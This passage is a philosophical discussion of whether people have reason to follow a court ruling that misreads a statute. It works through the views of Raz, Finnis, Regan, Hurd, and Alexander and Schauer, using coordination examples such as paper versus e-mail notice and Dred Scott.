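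Skill in reading can still help, because good readers are often good at working out what a requirement is for. Suppose the court also held that every notice must be sent in duplicate, because it mistakenly applied an old rule about deeds. Recipients throw the second copy away. A reader who traces the requirement to its source and learns what recipients do with the copies can see that nobody's plans depend on it. The reader still has a reason to use paper, but no reason to send two copies except the risk that a judge will void the notice.

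Even assuming the reader has understood the statute correctly, they may still misjudge other people. Raz refuses to give general advice about this kind of error. Human judgment is fallible and prone to bias, so some people should defer to authority on some subjects. But lawmakers make mistakes too, and he thinks uncritical deference has often led people to do terrible things out of a misguided sense of duty. Which risk is greater depends on the circumstances. Someone sending a notice who guesses wrong could be stuck with months of unwanted deliveries, while a stamp costs very little, so it makes sense to defer unless the facts about the recipient are clear.

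Another danger is that onlookers won't know why someone has made an exception. From across the valley, the walker's stove may look like a barbecue, and people may conclude that nobody follows the ban anymore. Raz counts preventing such misunderstandings as a possible reason to conform to a law that otherwise serves no purpose. An e-mail to a supplier who has agreed to accept it doesn't create this problem, because nobody else sees it.

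Judges may also choose a simple reading on purpose, insisting on paper even though they know the statute allows e-mail, because trials about whether an e-mail arrived are slow and expensive. Raz came to think that courts can legitimately do this sort of thing. As Finnis reports, Raz distinguished interpretations that conserve the law, which should reflect the lawmaker's intentions, from innovative ones, which change it. He thought a court could adopt an innovative interpretation even when the law was already settled, if the need to improve the law outweighed the need for continuity.

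Raz also held that a legislature really controls the law only when courts interpret its enactments in the conserving way. It seems to follow that a court that departs from a statute can't rely on the legislature's authority for its reading. The ruling's authority has to come from something else, such as getting people to act alike. The judges who overlooked the definition weren't trying to improve the law, but if firms that hear of their ruling start to watch for paper, it can still gain moral force as the barbecue ban did.

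### Ten years on

Raz calls Finnis's discussion of the river elegant, and agrees that it shows how a law can make a moral difference. He objects that Finnis treats the example as a model for all laws, and considers only the moment when people need coordination, lack it, and get it from a new law. Raz asks what happens ten years later. For simplicity, he supposes that either the scheme has become the general practice or people have long forgotten it.

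People have a reason to conform to a legal scheme if it has become common practice. If they have forgotten it, following the law serves no purpose, except perhaps to avoid penalties or prevent misunderstandings. The law is the same in both cases and only the practice differs, so Raz concludes that the reason to conform is the practice, not the law.

Raz doesn't consider what would happen if the practice continued without the law. Suppose the legislature repeals the ban on pollution after ten years, and every factory goes on filtering its waste. On Raz's account, an owner who has reason to keep the river clean still has that reason for as long as the others continue. That seems right at first, but soon each owner will have to replace a filter and will wonder whether the others will replace theirs. A law can keep supporting an established practice, so repealing the law could eventually destroy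 the reason to conform. Raz could accept this and still maintain that the law is a cause of the practice, while the practice gives people the reason.

In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Raz claimed that the moral reasons to take part in a cooperative scheme come entirely from the existence of the practice, and not at all from the law's role in creating or maintaining it. According to Finnis, Raz quietly withdrew and contradicted that claim in his article on the obligation to obey, but Raz gave it up only for new laws. The barbecue case contradicts the claim because there is no practice of abstaining when the ban begins, and Raz says that people must obey it anyway. A few pages later, though, he says that the reason to follow a well-established scheme is the practice and not the law.

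The two passages are consistent if both depend on what other people are likely to do. Before anyone has changed their behavior, the new law may be the best sign that they will. Ten years later, people can look at what others do. The same is true of a court's reading. Just after the ruling on notice, a firm can only guess whether others will watch for paper. After ten years of paper notices, a firm has the same reason to use paper even if it has never heard of the ruling. If others never followed the ruling, a lawyer who finds it in an old volume learns that ignoring it risks losing in court, but has no reason of coordination to follow it.

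Raz's argument works less well in new situations. Suppose that after ten years of paper notices, a company introduces a service that receives messages electronically and prints them at the recipient's office. No existing practice covers this, so firms will look to the words of the ruling to guess whether others will accept such notices. The ruling then affects what people expect of one another again, as it did at the beginning. New chemicals raise the same difficulty in the river example. People still need the law for unfamiliar cases even after a practice has taken over from it in familiar ones.

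### Finnis's reply

Finnis thinks Raz leaves out what people owe to those who followed the law before them. In *Philosophy of Law*, Finnis (2011) lists some of the needs that give people reason to keep treating a community's past choice of a scheme as binding. One is investors' need for enough stability to make risky projects worthwhile. Another is fairness over time, which requires people who benefited when others followed the rules to follow them in turn.

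Suppose a tannery buys an expensive filter when the river law takes effect. In the fifth year, a city builds a waterworks downstream, counting on the law to last. In the tenth, a paper mill opens and draws clean water from the river. On Raz's account, the mill's owners should ask what their waste would do to the river, given how everyone else now behaves. Finnis could add that the tannery helped pay for the clean water the mill uses, and that the city invested assuming newcomers would comply too.

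If the scheme has collapsed, this reply doesn't give the mill much reason to comply. The river is filthy again, and the mill's restraint would not benefit the tannery or save the waterworks. So Raz is still right that the reason disappears with the practice. If the scheme is working, fairness can strengthen the mill's reason to comply, provided Raz's objections to arguments from fairness fail.

Raz makes two such objections. He doubts that people owe anything for benefits they never requested and had no choice but to accept. He also argues that even where fairness requires people to contribute to a public good, an act can't be unfair if it neither harms anyone nor impedes the provision of any public good. The first objection is weaker for the mill, whose owners chose to build beside a clean river, than for someone born there. The second applies to fewer cases than it may seem to, because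 small amounts of pollution add up, and Raz accepts in the barbecue case that a difference matters "however little." It does seem to excuse the sender whose supplier is happy to accept e-mail. Other firms pay for stamps to get their own notices read, and the sender takes nothing from them.

Raz also says that Finnis's argument from the law as a seamless web is circular. Raz agrees that the law presents itself this way, but says this means people may not pick and choose which laws to follow only if they already have an obligation to obey. The charge would succeed if Finnis relied only on the law's description of itself, but he also appeals to fairness, as in the farmer's case, and that argument isn't circular.

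Finnis and Raz often agree about what people should do. Gavison concluded in *Natural Law, Positivism, and the Limits of Jurisprudence*, a 1982 review of their books, that they hold similar views about the obligation to obey but express them in different terms. Both would tell a firm to send its notice on paper if the recipient expects paper, and neither thinks people must obey every unjust law. They disagree about harmless breaches. Finnis makes exceptions only for serious injustice or a weighty competing duty, and neither applies to a walker who wants a hot lunch. Raz would say that the walker may have had no obligation in the first place.

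Finnis argues in the memoir that Raz's own theory leaves little room for this freedom. If governments are legitimate because they coordinate people to help them carry out their duties to one another, then governments depend to a significant extent on people's willingness to accept at least a defeasible duty to comply. A person who doesn't accept that duty withholds something this coordination needs.

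Raz had already complained that Finnis never tries to show that coordination requires general obedience. The grass on the hillside will grow back if 950 groups stop lighting fires, even if they stop only for fear of a fine. Finnis's premise is more plausible where inspectors can't see what people do, as with income that leaves no records. It is much less plausible for notices, since anyone who uses a form the recipient ignores has a problem whether or not they feel any duty to the court. And even if coordination did require most people to accept a general duty, that wouldn't mean each law binds each person. Finnis reports that Raz later argued, similarly, that the value of promising as a practice doesn't make every promise binding.

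Finnis's position also limits the force of mistaken rulings. Once the appeals are over, Finnis says, the law for the parties' own dispute is whatever the final judgment declared, right or wrong. But the judgment doesn't settle the law for other courts, lawyers or members of the public. They have to consider how it fits with the rest of the law, and may reasonably give it little or no weight as a precedent even while officials are enforcing it against the losing party. So the two firms in the original lawsuit have to accept the ruling about paper notice, but a careful reader at a third firm needs a further reason to follow it.

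### Duke's defense and the value of belonging

The stronger defense that Duke finds in Finnis is that the common good is part of each person's own good. If so, people who break the laws of a well-ordered community may damage their own good even when nobody else suffers, which offers an answer to Raz's point about harmless breaches. Duke argues that Raz's critique doesn't adequately address this defense.

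Raz discusses a similar idea in his reply to Finnis, where he compares membership in a community to friendship. Nobody has to form a particular friendship, but friends owe each other loyalty, and a person can be disloyal to a friend without harming them. In the same way, some people come to see the law as their own and obey it as an expression of trust in their community. Raz calls this attitude respect for law. It is valuable in itself if the community deserves it, and people who have it have an obligation to obey even when breaking the law would hurt nobody. But nobody has a duty to feel this way, and many people don't.

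The disagreement is therefore about whether this kind of attachment is optional. As Finnis notes, Raz moved slightly closer to the other side in *The Morality of Freedom*, writing that people who withhold consent or respect do wrong only exceptionally, rather than never, as he had said earlier. The comparison with friendship supports Raz, because people choose their friends. But most people don't choose the country they grow up in, and in that respect a country is more like a family. Someone who believes that children owe loyalty to parents they didn't choose may find Duke's version more convincing.

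Even if Duke is right, loyalty to the community alone doesn't settle whether to follow a court that has misread a statute. The legislature that allowed electronic notice and the court that insisted on paper are both institutions of that community. A reader who knows that the judges missed the definition therefore needs another reason to prefer the ruling, such as the fact that other firms are acting on it.

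## Regan: a directive matters through what it leads others to do

The American legal philosopher Donald Regan distinguished a court's ruling from the practice of following it, which are easy to treat as a single reason because they usually develop together. *Law's Halo* (1986) compares two drivers who are subject to the same law, one at a red light in the desert and the other at a red light in traffic. Regan stipulates that nobody sees the desert driver, so running the light would set no bad example, and that running it would not weaken the driver's resolve to obey other laws when obedience does some good. Under those conditions, the driver has no reason to stop. In traffic, people with a green light drive into the junction because they expect the cross traffic to wait, and so the law creates a moral obligation to stop.

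Like Raz, Regan concludes that people have no general moral obligation to obey the law. But he is unhappy with treating law as a morally neutral fact or as just a useful technique, and he wants to justify at least part of what he calls its moral halo. On his view, the halo is justified in matters of coordination because the law changes what people do and what they expect of one another. A mistaken ruling can therefore matter a great deal, but only through its effects.

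### Signs and what they are signs of

Regan distinguishes intrinsic reasons from indicative ones. An intrinsic reason is a fact that matters to action in itself, while an indicative reason is a fact that matters only as a sign of other reasons. Kokešová (2025), in *Donald Regan vs. servisní koncepce autority*, a Czech article on his theory, illustrates this with a chemical. If the chemical is harmful, that is an intrinsic reason not to swallow it. If an animal died after eating some, its death is an indicative reason not to. If a vet then discovered that someone had shot the animal, its death would no longer be a reason to avoid the chemical.

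Regan thinks that directives are usually indicative reasons. A government tends to have good information, so its ban on a chemical is probably a sign that the chemical is dangerous, and the danger is the reason to leave it alone. Raz held that a legitimate directive is itself a reason and also replaces some of the other reasons. Regan (1990), in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"*, grants that his political philosophy and Raz's look very similar from a distance. On most points they at least agreed about what their disagreement was, but Regan thought they didn't agree even on that when it came to how directives give reasons. They also disagreed about whether someone who follows an authority in the proper way is obeying it.

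Someone who knows that a sign is misleading can disregard it. So if rulings mattered only as signs, a careful reader who saw that the ruling requiring paper was mistaken could disregard it and send an e-mail.

### Rules for people who can't check every case

People often have neither the time nor the information to check whether a sign is right in a particular case. Regan thinks they should then adopt what he calls an indicator-rule, which tells them to act on an unusually reliable sign without investigating each case.

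His example, as Kokešová reports it, is a university teacher who might begin an intimate relationship with a student. Students are adults, but most are young and in a subordinate position, so the relationship will probably be unequal, and the student may feel unable to end it. The teacher can almost never be sure that a particular student would come to no harm, so it is safer to adopt a rule against such relationships and apply it automatically.

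The teacher can still replace the rule. Suppose one of the students is the teacher's age, has no plans to finish the degree and doesn't care about grades. The rule now looks too strict, and the teacher may adopt a narrower one that allows this relationship. Regan thinks people shouldn't go looking for such exceptions, because a rule they keep re-examining saves them nothing. But once they come across a better rule, they no longer have a reason to follow the old one.

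An indicator-rule can also be a rule to follow another person's judgment. For example, a teacher might resolve to do whatever a wise friend advises about students. Similarly, Regan thinks people have reason to adopt a rule of following an authority's directives on subjects where the authority does better than they would.

For a firm without a lawyer, "use the form of notice the high court requires" is a sensible indicator-rule. The court usually reads statutes correctly, and checking its reading would cost the firm more than it could hope to gain. The careful reader has a better guide to what this statute means and should stop relying on the rule for that purpose, but should still use it to predict which messages the supplier's clerk will see.

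### How a ruling changes the facts

In *Authority and Value* (1989), Regan argues that an authority can help people coordinate by making one solution salient, just as an obvious meeting place stands out to friends who have lost one another in a crowd. This works if each person expects the others to follow the authority's directives, even if nobody believes that the directives are new reasons for action.

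In the later article, Regan says that a directive of this kind may do more than indicate other facts. It still matters because of its connection with other facts, but the connection is causal, because the directive can create the salience that people then act on. Similarly, a thermometer can show that a room is warm and a stove can make it warm, but your reason to take off your coat is the warmth itself.

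Suppose that before the ruling some suppliers watched the post and others watched their inboxes, so senders had to guess which to use. Then the court announces that only paper counts. The trade press reports the decision, so each firm hears of it and can assume that the others have too. Suppliers now expect more notices by post and assign their clerks to read it. Senders expect this and print their notices, and each month of printed notices gives suppliers more reason to keep their clerks on the post. A firm that wants to end a contract always had a reason to get its notice read, and that reason now favors paper because the ruling has led the supplier's clerk to read the post and ignore the inbox.

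All of this could happen without the ruling. If the court had ruled in favor of e-mail, but the trade press had reported the opposite and every firm had believed it, the clerk would be opening the same envelopes. A sender would have the same reason to print the notice, apart from the risk that a judge would later refuse to recognize an e-mailed one.

This also means that a sender should not weigh the ruling and the clerk's habit of reading only the post as two separate reasons, because that would count the same consideration twice. Requests are different because, as Hurd points out, when a friend asks for help, the request is a reason to help in addition to the friend's need.

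Regan argues that a law can create expectations even if people don't believe they have a moral obligation to obey it. A supplier that thinks no one is morally obliged to obey courts will still put its clerk by the post if it expects senders to print. Some senders may print because they respect the court, and others because they fear losing a lawsuit. The economist Rasmusen (2015), reviewing McAdams's *The Expressive Powers of Law*, thinks that coercion dominates law as such, although a considerable part of law serves other uses such as coordination. If he is right, the practice may have started more because senders feared their notices would be void than because the ruling was prominent. Regan's argument holds either way, since it requires only that the ruling changed what people do and expect.

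Kokešová raises a different objection, that Regan's authorities give people new reasons after all. She borrows her terms from the philosopher David Enoch. A pedestrian who steps into the road only triggers a reason the driver already had, the reason not to kill people. An employer who orders a report also triggers an existing reason, the employee's reason to follow orders, but gives the employee a new reason as well, because the employer's will determines that the employee must write this report and not do something else. Regan wants authorities to be like the pedestrian, but Kokešová thinks they are like the employer, because someone who has adopted the rule of following an authority's directives can comply only by doing what the authority wants, and the authority knows this.

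That seems a fair criticism of indicator-rules that name an authority, but it has less force where a directive matters by changing the facts. In another of Enoch's examples, a brutal dictator's son, who has no authority of his own, tells you to do something. If you refuse, he will be angry, and then his father will hurt innocent people. Your reason to do as the son says is the reason you already had to protect the innocent, so you can ignore him if you find another way to protect them. The sender of a notice is in a similar position. The sender needs someone to read the notice, and a phone call asking the clerk to check the inbox might achieve that without any paper, so the court's will doesn't determine what would satisfy the sender's reason.

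Regan's side of this dispute has gained support. Gur (2019), in *Legal Facts and Reasons for Action*, reports that "deflationary" views are increasingly dominant among legal philosophers. On these views, the law can point to or trigger reasons that people already have, but cannot create new ones.

But even a strong critic of Raz can treat coordination as a special case. In *Requiem for a Concept*, Moore (2023) says that expert advice changes only what people should believe about their reasons. He groups coordination separately, with promises and consent, where people at least seem able to create obligations. If people are obligated to solve a coordination problem, and a salient social rule solves it, they become obligated to obey that rule. Regan could accept this much. Drivers already have a duty not to injure one another, and once everyone keeps right, they can fulfill it only by keeping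 right. Firms have no comparable duty to arrive at a common form of notice, so the sender's reason to print is mainly prudential.

### The exchange with Raz

*Authority and Value* appeared in a law review symposium on Raz's work, and Raz answered it in the same volume with *Facing Up* (1989). As Regan describes the reply, Raz made an important addition to his earlier account of coordination. He suggested that a central part of a government's contribution is to help people recognize that they share a coordination problem. In the game theorists' usual sense, people have a coordination problem only if they all know the basic situation, want to coordinate, and know the same of one another. They have to recognize that they share the problem before they can solve it, and recognizing this is itself a coordination problem, because each person has to identify the others who are ready to coordinate,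 and they must all know that they have identified one another.

Suppose suppliers keep missing notices and each blames a careless clerk. Nobody realizes that the trouble comes from firms watching different channels. A widely reported lawsuit over a lost notice then shows them all that they have the same problem, along with a possible solution. A firm that had worked out the cause on its own could have done little until the others noticed it too.

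Regan thought Raz was "absolutely right" about this. He had not noticed that governments perform this service, but he had met the underlying difficulty in his book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). That book sets out a decision procedure for people who want to cooperate in doing the most good, and he admits that the full version has a "repellent complexity." He blames this entirely on the need for the cooperators to recognize their shared problem. (He adds that where many people are involved, they may not need to identify one another perfectly.)

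But he denied that this makes directives intrinsic reasons. When a government shows people that they share a problem, it changes what they know about one another, and that change is another effect of the directive. Regan also thought Raz had virtually conceded the point by saying that individuals are justified in ignoring a government's attempt to start a coordinating practice if the practice does not catch on. If a directive mattered in itself, it should still count for something even if everyone else ignored it.

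Raz might answer that a directive is a reason in itself, on the condition that the practice catches on. Similarly, a theater ticket is worthless if the show is cancelled, but otherwise the ticket itself entitles its holder to a seat. The concession alone doesn't rule this answer out. We can test it by comparing two regions where every clerk opens the post and ignores the inbox. In one region the practice began with a ruling, and in the other it developed by custom. Leaving aside lawsuits and the chance that one practice will last longer, senders in both regions have the same reason to use paper. The ruling therefore adds nothing once the practice is fixed, as Raz had argued about ten-year-old laws.

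Regan found a more general tension in Raz's theory. Under the normal justification thesis, authorities are useful because they help people do what other reasons already require. He thought it odd to add that their instructions also matter in themselves.

Raz and Regan also disagreed about clear mistakes, which bears directly on a court that has overlooked a definition. Raz had left open whether a clear mistake puts a directive outside an authority's jurisdiction (the matters it has power to decide). Regan replied that people don't normally think it does. A clear mistake can occur in the sort of case that the authority usually decides better than the individual. He argued that if the normal justification thesis ever makes a directive an intrinsic reason, it should do so in such a case too.

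So Raz could hold that the paper ruling is a reason in itself despite its plain error, or he could give up the claim that rulings are intrinsic reasons. Regan doesn't have to choose, because he can treat the ruling's two roles separately. The mistake makes the ruling useless as a sign of what the statute means, but it doesn't change what the ruling led suppliers to do.

### Hurd's weather forecaster

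Regan treats coordination as an exception, in which a directive is more than a sign. In *Sovereignty in Silence* (1990), Heidi Hurd proposes reading a statute as the legislature's description of the best arrangement, not as an order. The legislature would then have only theoretical authority, like a doctor or a weather forecaster, but Hurd thought it could still solve coordination problems.

Raz had argued that an expert can't solve a coordination problem. An expert can tell you that driving on the left and driving on the right are both acceptable, but he can't tell you which to choose without knowing what others will do, because neither side is correct in advance.

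Hurd replies that the conclusion is overstated and gives the example of people planning a picnic. Each knows that the others won't come if it looks like rain. All of them customarily check the weather report before outdoor activities, so when it predicts rain, each expects the others to stay at home. The forecaster has coordinated them without telling anyone what to do.

A custom makes this possible, and Hurd defines custom by adapting Lewis's account of convention. It is common knowledge among the picnickers that most of them check the forecast and expect the others to. They also know that most of them want each person to check it as long as the rest do, and that they would rather have some common guide than none. These facts are part of why they check it.

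Hurd thinks a similar custom could grow up around a legislature. People would consult its statutes at first because they are a fairly reliable guide to how people ought to act. (She expects them to be reliable partly because the legislature has resources for finding facts and its members need to justify bills in terms of the public interest.) As this became common knowledge, people would expect one another to consult the statutes too. The habit would then carry over to questions with several equally good answers. If the legislature described driving on the right, drivers would expect others to have consulted the same statute, and would keep right. This would create a new moral fact, because an established solution is worth preserving. The statute would have helped bring about this fact and would then be a sign of it.

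Hurd says that to the extent a legislature misdescribes what is best, it fails to have authority. But people can still have a reason to follow a mistaken description, because others may keep following the custom. Suppose the forecast predicts rain and one picnicker, a meteorologist, correctly expects a clear sky, but the others stay at home. If she goes to the park, she will have good weather and nobody to share the food with. To save the picnic, she would have to convince the others, and each of them would have to know that the rest were convinced.

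The careful reader is in the meteorologist's position. Even if the reader published a decisive article showing that the judges were wrong, and every firm read it, senders would still have reason to print until they expected suppliers to move their clerks. The practice could break up if firms came to doubt what other firms will do, but a firm can know that the judges were wrong without having that doubt.

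Hurd's solution works best when nobody wants to be an exception. She contrasts this with a public lawn that people cross to save time. As on Raz's hillside, each walker would most like to be the only exception, so knowing that others will keep off doesn't help. For such cases, Hurd relies on the legislature's guidance about what morality requires and on penalties for people who aren't motivated by morality.

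### Setting judgment aside, or counting what others expect

Regan and Hurd would have the sender weigh what the recipient expects along with everything else that matters, while Raz would have the sender set some considerations aside. Raz still lets people form their own judgment of what would be best, but not act on it where a legitimate directive applies, as Perry (1989) explains in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*. In Raz's example, a soldier disregards an order and does what was in fact the better thing. The superior officer feels torn, conceding that the soldier was right on the merits but still thinking it wrong to have ignored the order.

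It is hard to imagine a supplier feeling torn about an e-mail that it received and read in time. A common form of notice is meant to get notices read, and this one was. So in an ordinary coordination problem, the considerations all seem to be weighed together, with none excluded.

Regan's and Raz's answers also often lead to the same conduct. If a sender learns that a supplier has dismissed its mail clerk and now reads only e-mail, both would permit an e-mail. Raz would permit it because, in his theory, a directive excludes only some reasons, and the reason here concerns a fact the court had no chance to consider. A busy firm that adopts Regan's indicator-rule will mostly behave like a firm that treats the ruling as binding.

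The answers can differ when the sender is unsure whether the recipient checks paper or e-mail, and e-mail offers the sender a benefit that the court could have considered, such as speed. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the recipient reads only paper and a 40 percent chance that it reads only e-mail. A paper notice is worth 1 to the sender if read, an e-mail is worth more if read because it arrives sooner, and an unread notice is worth nothing. The recipient gains 1 from any notice it reads.

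| How the sender decides | If a read e-mail is worth 1.6 to the sender | If a read e-mail is worth 2.5 to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts only its own gains** | E-mail (0.64 against 0.60) | E-mail (1.00 against 0.60) |
| **Counts both firms' gains** | Paper (1.20 against 1.04) | E-mail (1.40 against 1.20) |
| **Sets speed aside** | Paper | Paper |

When e-mail is only somewhat better, a selfish sender risks using it, but a sender who cares about both firms prints the notice, as would one who sets speed aside. So part of what pre-emption seems to add comes from counting the other party's interests. When e-mail is much better, pre-emption does make a difference, because a sender who weighs everything will use e-mail and one who sets speed aside will not.

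Raz's best argument for setting speed aside is that doing so makes senders easier to predict. A supplier needs to know only what the court decided if all senders treat the ruling as settling the question, but if they weigh speed each time, the supplier has to guess how much each one values it and may end up paying someone to watch both channels. As with the barbecue ban, the difficulty is that a single e-mail adds little to this problem, so a sender who considers that effect will rarely be swayed by it, even though many such e-mails could undermine the practice.

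Regan could reply that this shows only that it would be good if senders treated the ruling as binding in itself. In discussing Raz's views on consent, Regan objects that it is circular to argue that something is an intrinsic reason because it would be good if it were. A sender can adopt an indicator-rule for the sake of predictability without believing that the court has made speed irrelevant.

The sender has another reason for caution, because the estimate of 60 percent may be wrong, and people who want to use e-mail may be too ready to believe that someone will read it. If the true chance that the recipient reads only paper is 85 percent, paper is the better choice in every box of the table. Perry says that excluding reasons in the way Raz describes is a rational strategy for people who are uncertain what they ought to do, but that other strategies let them still consider the underlying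 reasons. A firm might, for instance, depart from the ruling only if the recipient has confirmed in writing that it reads e-mail.

The case for setting judgment aside therefore seems to depend more on how badly people predict one another than on the need to coordinate. That case is strongest when a practice is new or breaking down. But once 95 percent of recipients read only paper, even a selfish sender would risk sending an e-mail only if a read e-mail were worth more than nineteen times as much as a read paper notice.

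## Alexander and Schauer: following a court that has misread the law

Finnis, Raz and Regan wrote mostly about legislation, and their arguments have to be extended somewhat to cover a court that has misread a statute. The American legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer wrote about courts directly. In *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation* (1997), they argued that every official in the United States should follow the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, even when the official believes the Court is wrong. Their reason is close to Finnis's view that a community must keep to the solution it has selected, but they apply it to disagreements about what a legal text means.

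### The claim in Cooper v. Aaron

In 1954 the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states may not segregate public schools by race. Arkansas had not been a party to that case, and its officials resisted desegregation in Little Rock. The Court answered them in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958). Blackman (2019), in *The Irrepressible Myth of Cooper v. Aaron*, finds two claims in the decision, which he calls judicial supremacy and judicial universality. Judicial supremacy is the claim that a majority of the justices can declare the supreme law of the land with finality. Judicial universality is the claim that their reading of the Constitution binds everyone, not only the parties to the lawsuit.

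Blackman thinks *Cooper* led people to confuse judgments with precedents. A judgment is the order that ends a lawsuit, and the parties have to obey it. A precedent is the reading of the law that the court used to reach that order, and it is not automatically enforceable against anyone else.

By the 1990s most scholars agreed that officials did not have to treat the Court's opinions as authoritative. Attorney General Edwin Meese had argued in a 1986 speech that all three branches of government were responsible for interpreting the Constitution. In 1994 Michael Paulsen, a law professor who defended officials' right to defy the Court, asked whether anybody would still defend judicial supremacy. Edward Hartnett's *A Matter of Judgment, Not a Matter of Opinion* (1999) recounts that Alexander and Schauer responded by defending it.

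### The argument and what supports it

Their argument has five steps:

1. People disagree about what ought to be done, and a central purpose of law is to settle the matter so that they can act together.
2. A law can settle it only if people follow the law even when they think it is mistaken.
3. People also disagree about what the law means, and if all officials act on their own readings, the law has settled nothing wherever those readings differ.
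4. There should therefore be one interpreter whose readings everyone else follows, even when they think a reading is mistaken.
5. The Supreme Court can do this job best.

In *Defending Judicial Supremacy*, a reply to their critics, Alexander and Schauer (2000) illustrate the second and fourth steps with Bill Clinton. The Constitution bars a president from seeking a third term, and Clinton was expected to respect that whatever he thought of term limits. They argue that, for the same reason, he should have refused to sign a bill that plainly contradicted a recent, unanimous free speech decision by the Court. He could still have said that the justices were wrong, just as a driver can keep to 55 miles an hour while campaigning for a limit of 70.

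Alexander and Schauer think it should be easier to accept a mistaken interpretation than a mistaken constitution. Someone who obeys a constitutional rule they consider immoral has already agreed not to act on their own moral view, so giving up their own reading of a document is a small further step. But whether the step is small depends on why they obeyed in the first place. Someone who obeys statutes out of respect for the legislature has no reason to follow judges who overlooked what it enacted, while the judges' rule may do just as well for someone who obeys because people need a common rule.

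Several critics pointed out that the Constitution never names the Court as its final interpreter. Alexander and Schauer accept this, and are even willing to assume that the Constitution rejects the idea, but they reply that no text can establish its own authority. To show this, they made up a constitution that named the two of them as its supreme interpreters. It would take effect once they had signed it and announced the signing in the journal that published their reply. They signed it, and it met all its own conditions, but it binds nobody because Americans don't accept it. The Constitution of 1787 is law because people accept it now, and if they also accept that the Court's readings are binding, that rule has the same standing.

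This makes the Court's authority depend on what people do, as one would expect from the coordination argument. Alexander and Schauer admit that it also makes that authority fragile. They add that acceptance can survive a lot of disagreement, since many people hated the decisions striking down early New Deal laws and banning prayer in public schools without widely denying the Court's authority.

Alexander and Schauer also argue from accuracy. They explain in a footnote that the case for following rules and precedents typically depends on whether people would make fewer errors over time by treating the settlement as conclusive or by acting on their own judgment. This gives the average official a good reason to follow the court. It doesn't give one to a reader who makes fewer errors about statutes than the court does, so for that reader the argument has to rest on the value of having the question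 settled.

Alexander and Schauer think this value is greatest when people object only to the Court's interpretation and not to the resulting rule. A reader who sees that the statute allows e-mail, but thinks paper notice is the better policy, gives up only fidelity to the text by following the ruling. When people also think the rule is bad, they still want officials to follow it, because nearly every dispute about constitutional meaning also involves a dispute about policy. If officials could ignore readings they thought wrong and harmful, a police officer who disliked the Court's rules on search warrants could stop applying for them.

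The article concerns officials and the Constitution, whereas the firm sending notice is a private party dealing with a statute. Most of the argument's steps carry over, since firms disagree about statutes as much as officials disagree about constitutions. A mistaken reading of a statute is also easier to live with, because the legislature can correct it with ordinary legislation. But the argument may be weaker for statutes. *Alexander's Constitutionalism* (2018) holds that settling a constitutional right is valuable in itself, because it publicly recognizes the state's duty to honor the right, while other legal settlements are valuable only for results such as coordination and predictability. If that is right, a court's misreading of a commercial statute deserves to be followed only to the extent that following it brings those results.

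### Lincoln and Dred Scott

The hardest case for Alexander and Schauer is *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the Supreme Court held that Black people could not be citizens and that Congress could not keep slavery out of the territories. Abraham Lincoln said he would recognize the Court's decisions in favor of slave owners but would oppose them "as a political rule." He accepted the judgment, so he would not try to free Dred Scott by force, but he did not accept the ruling as a precedent and would vote in Congress to ban slavery in the territories.

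Officials who think the Court has misread the Constitution could treat the decision as binding only on the parties, as having some weight for everyone else, or as having the same force as the Constitution. Alexander and Schauer endorsed the third view in an encyclopedia entry in 2000. But they didn't want to condemn Lincoln. They had written in 1997 that the duty to follow the Court can be overridden, because following it may sometimes be a greater wrong than defying it.

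In *Ducking Dred Scott* (1998), Sherwin agreed with Alexander and Schauer about *Cooper* but objected to their concession that officials may weigh the duty to obey the Court against other considerations. She thought this gave up what they had gained, because officials would weigh the duty differently and again disagree about what to do. She proposed that officials obey the Court in every case. Some of the Court's mistakes might then last indefinitely, but she expected officials who looked for exceptions to make more mistakes in total, partly because they would underrate the value of settlement.

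In *Nonjudicial Constitutional Interpretation, Authoritative Settlement, and a New Agenda for Research*, Peabody (1999) doubted that a rule collapses once people make exceptions to it. He gave the example of drivers, who keep stopping at red lights even though they will go through one that is obviously broken. A Massachusetts police officer told him that driving through a broken light was technically against the law there.

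His example works because drivers mostly agree on which lights are broken, so they can make the exception and still predict what other drivers will do. Officials in the 1850s did not agree about *Dred Scott*, and if each had decided whether it was wicked enough to ignore, they would have divided as they already had over slavery. Sherwin is therefore right that exceptions weaken settlement a good deal where people disagree most. But it doesn't follow that Lincoln should have accepted *Dred Scott* to avoid making an exception.

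### The gap

Alexander and Schauer answered Sherwin by distinguishing what an authority should demand from what a person subject to it should do. The Court could be right to demand obedience from everyone, including Lincoln, even if Lincoln was right to disobey. Alexander calls this difference "the gap," and Schauer called it the asymmetry of authority.

A mistaken reading can produce such a gap even when little is at stake. Suppose 100 senders feel sure their suppliers read e-mail, but only 20 are right. An e-mail that gets read saves the sender 1 unit of cost compared with paper, and an unread one adds 10 units in unwanted deliveries. If all 100 act on their own judgment, they save 20 units and lose 800, a net loss of 780. A judge who can't tell the two groups apart has good reason to hold everyone to paper, although 20 senders would have done better with e-mail.

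The gap explains how both sides can be right, but it doesn't fully answer Sherwin's objection. Officials who learn that they may be right to disobey will sometimes disobey, whatever the Court demands. Alexander and Schauer's 1997 remedy was to make disobedience painful, even for people with good moral reasons for it. This may keep the law settled, but it would also punish some people who did nothing wrong.

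Alexander (2010), in *What Are Constitutions, and What Should (and Can) They Do?*, presents the difficulty as a paradox. Any rule definite enough to settle a question will sometimes require the wrong thing, and it will settle the question only if people follow it even then. But if moral reasons always come first, following the rule in those cases is acting against reason. People therefore have moral reasons to seek settlement, but acting on moral reasons seems to prevent them from achieving it.

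Coordination partly resolves this paradox. A reader who prints a notice because the supplier's clerk opens only the post is still acting on their own judgment. But people who could depart from the ruling successfully, like the 20 senders whose suppliers do read e-mail, would have to set their judgment aside to follow it.

### When the Court itself unsettles things

Alexander and Schauer's argument assumes that courts settle the law more than they unsettle it. Robert Nagel, a constitutional scholar, objected that they had exaggerated the Court's stability, since the justices often change their doctrine. They replied that the size of the changes matters as well as the number. Household current that constantly varies between 108 and 112 volts is steadier for most purposes than current that stays within a tenth of a volt of 110 for six days and drops to 62 or jumps to 154 on the seventh. They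 suspect that the Court makes frequent small changes and that Congress or the president would make larger ones, though they concede that nobody has measured this.

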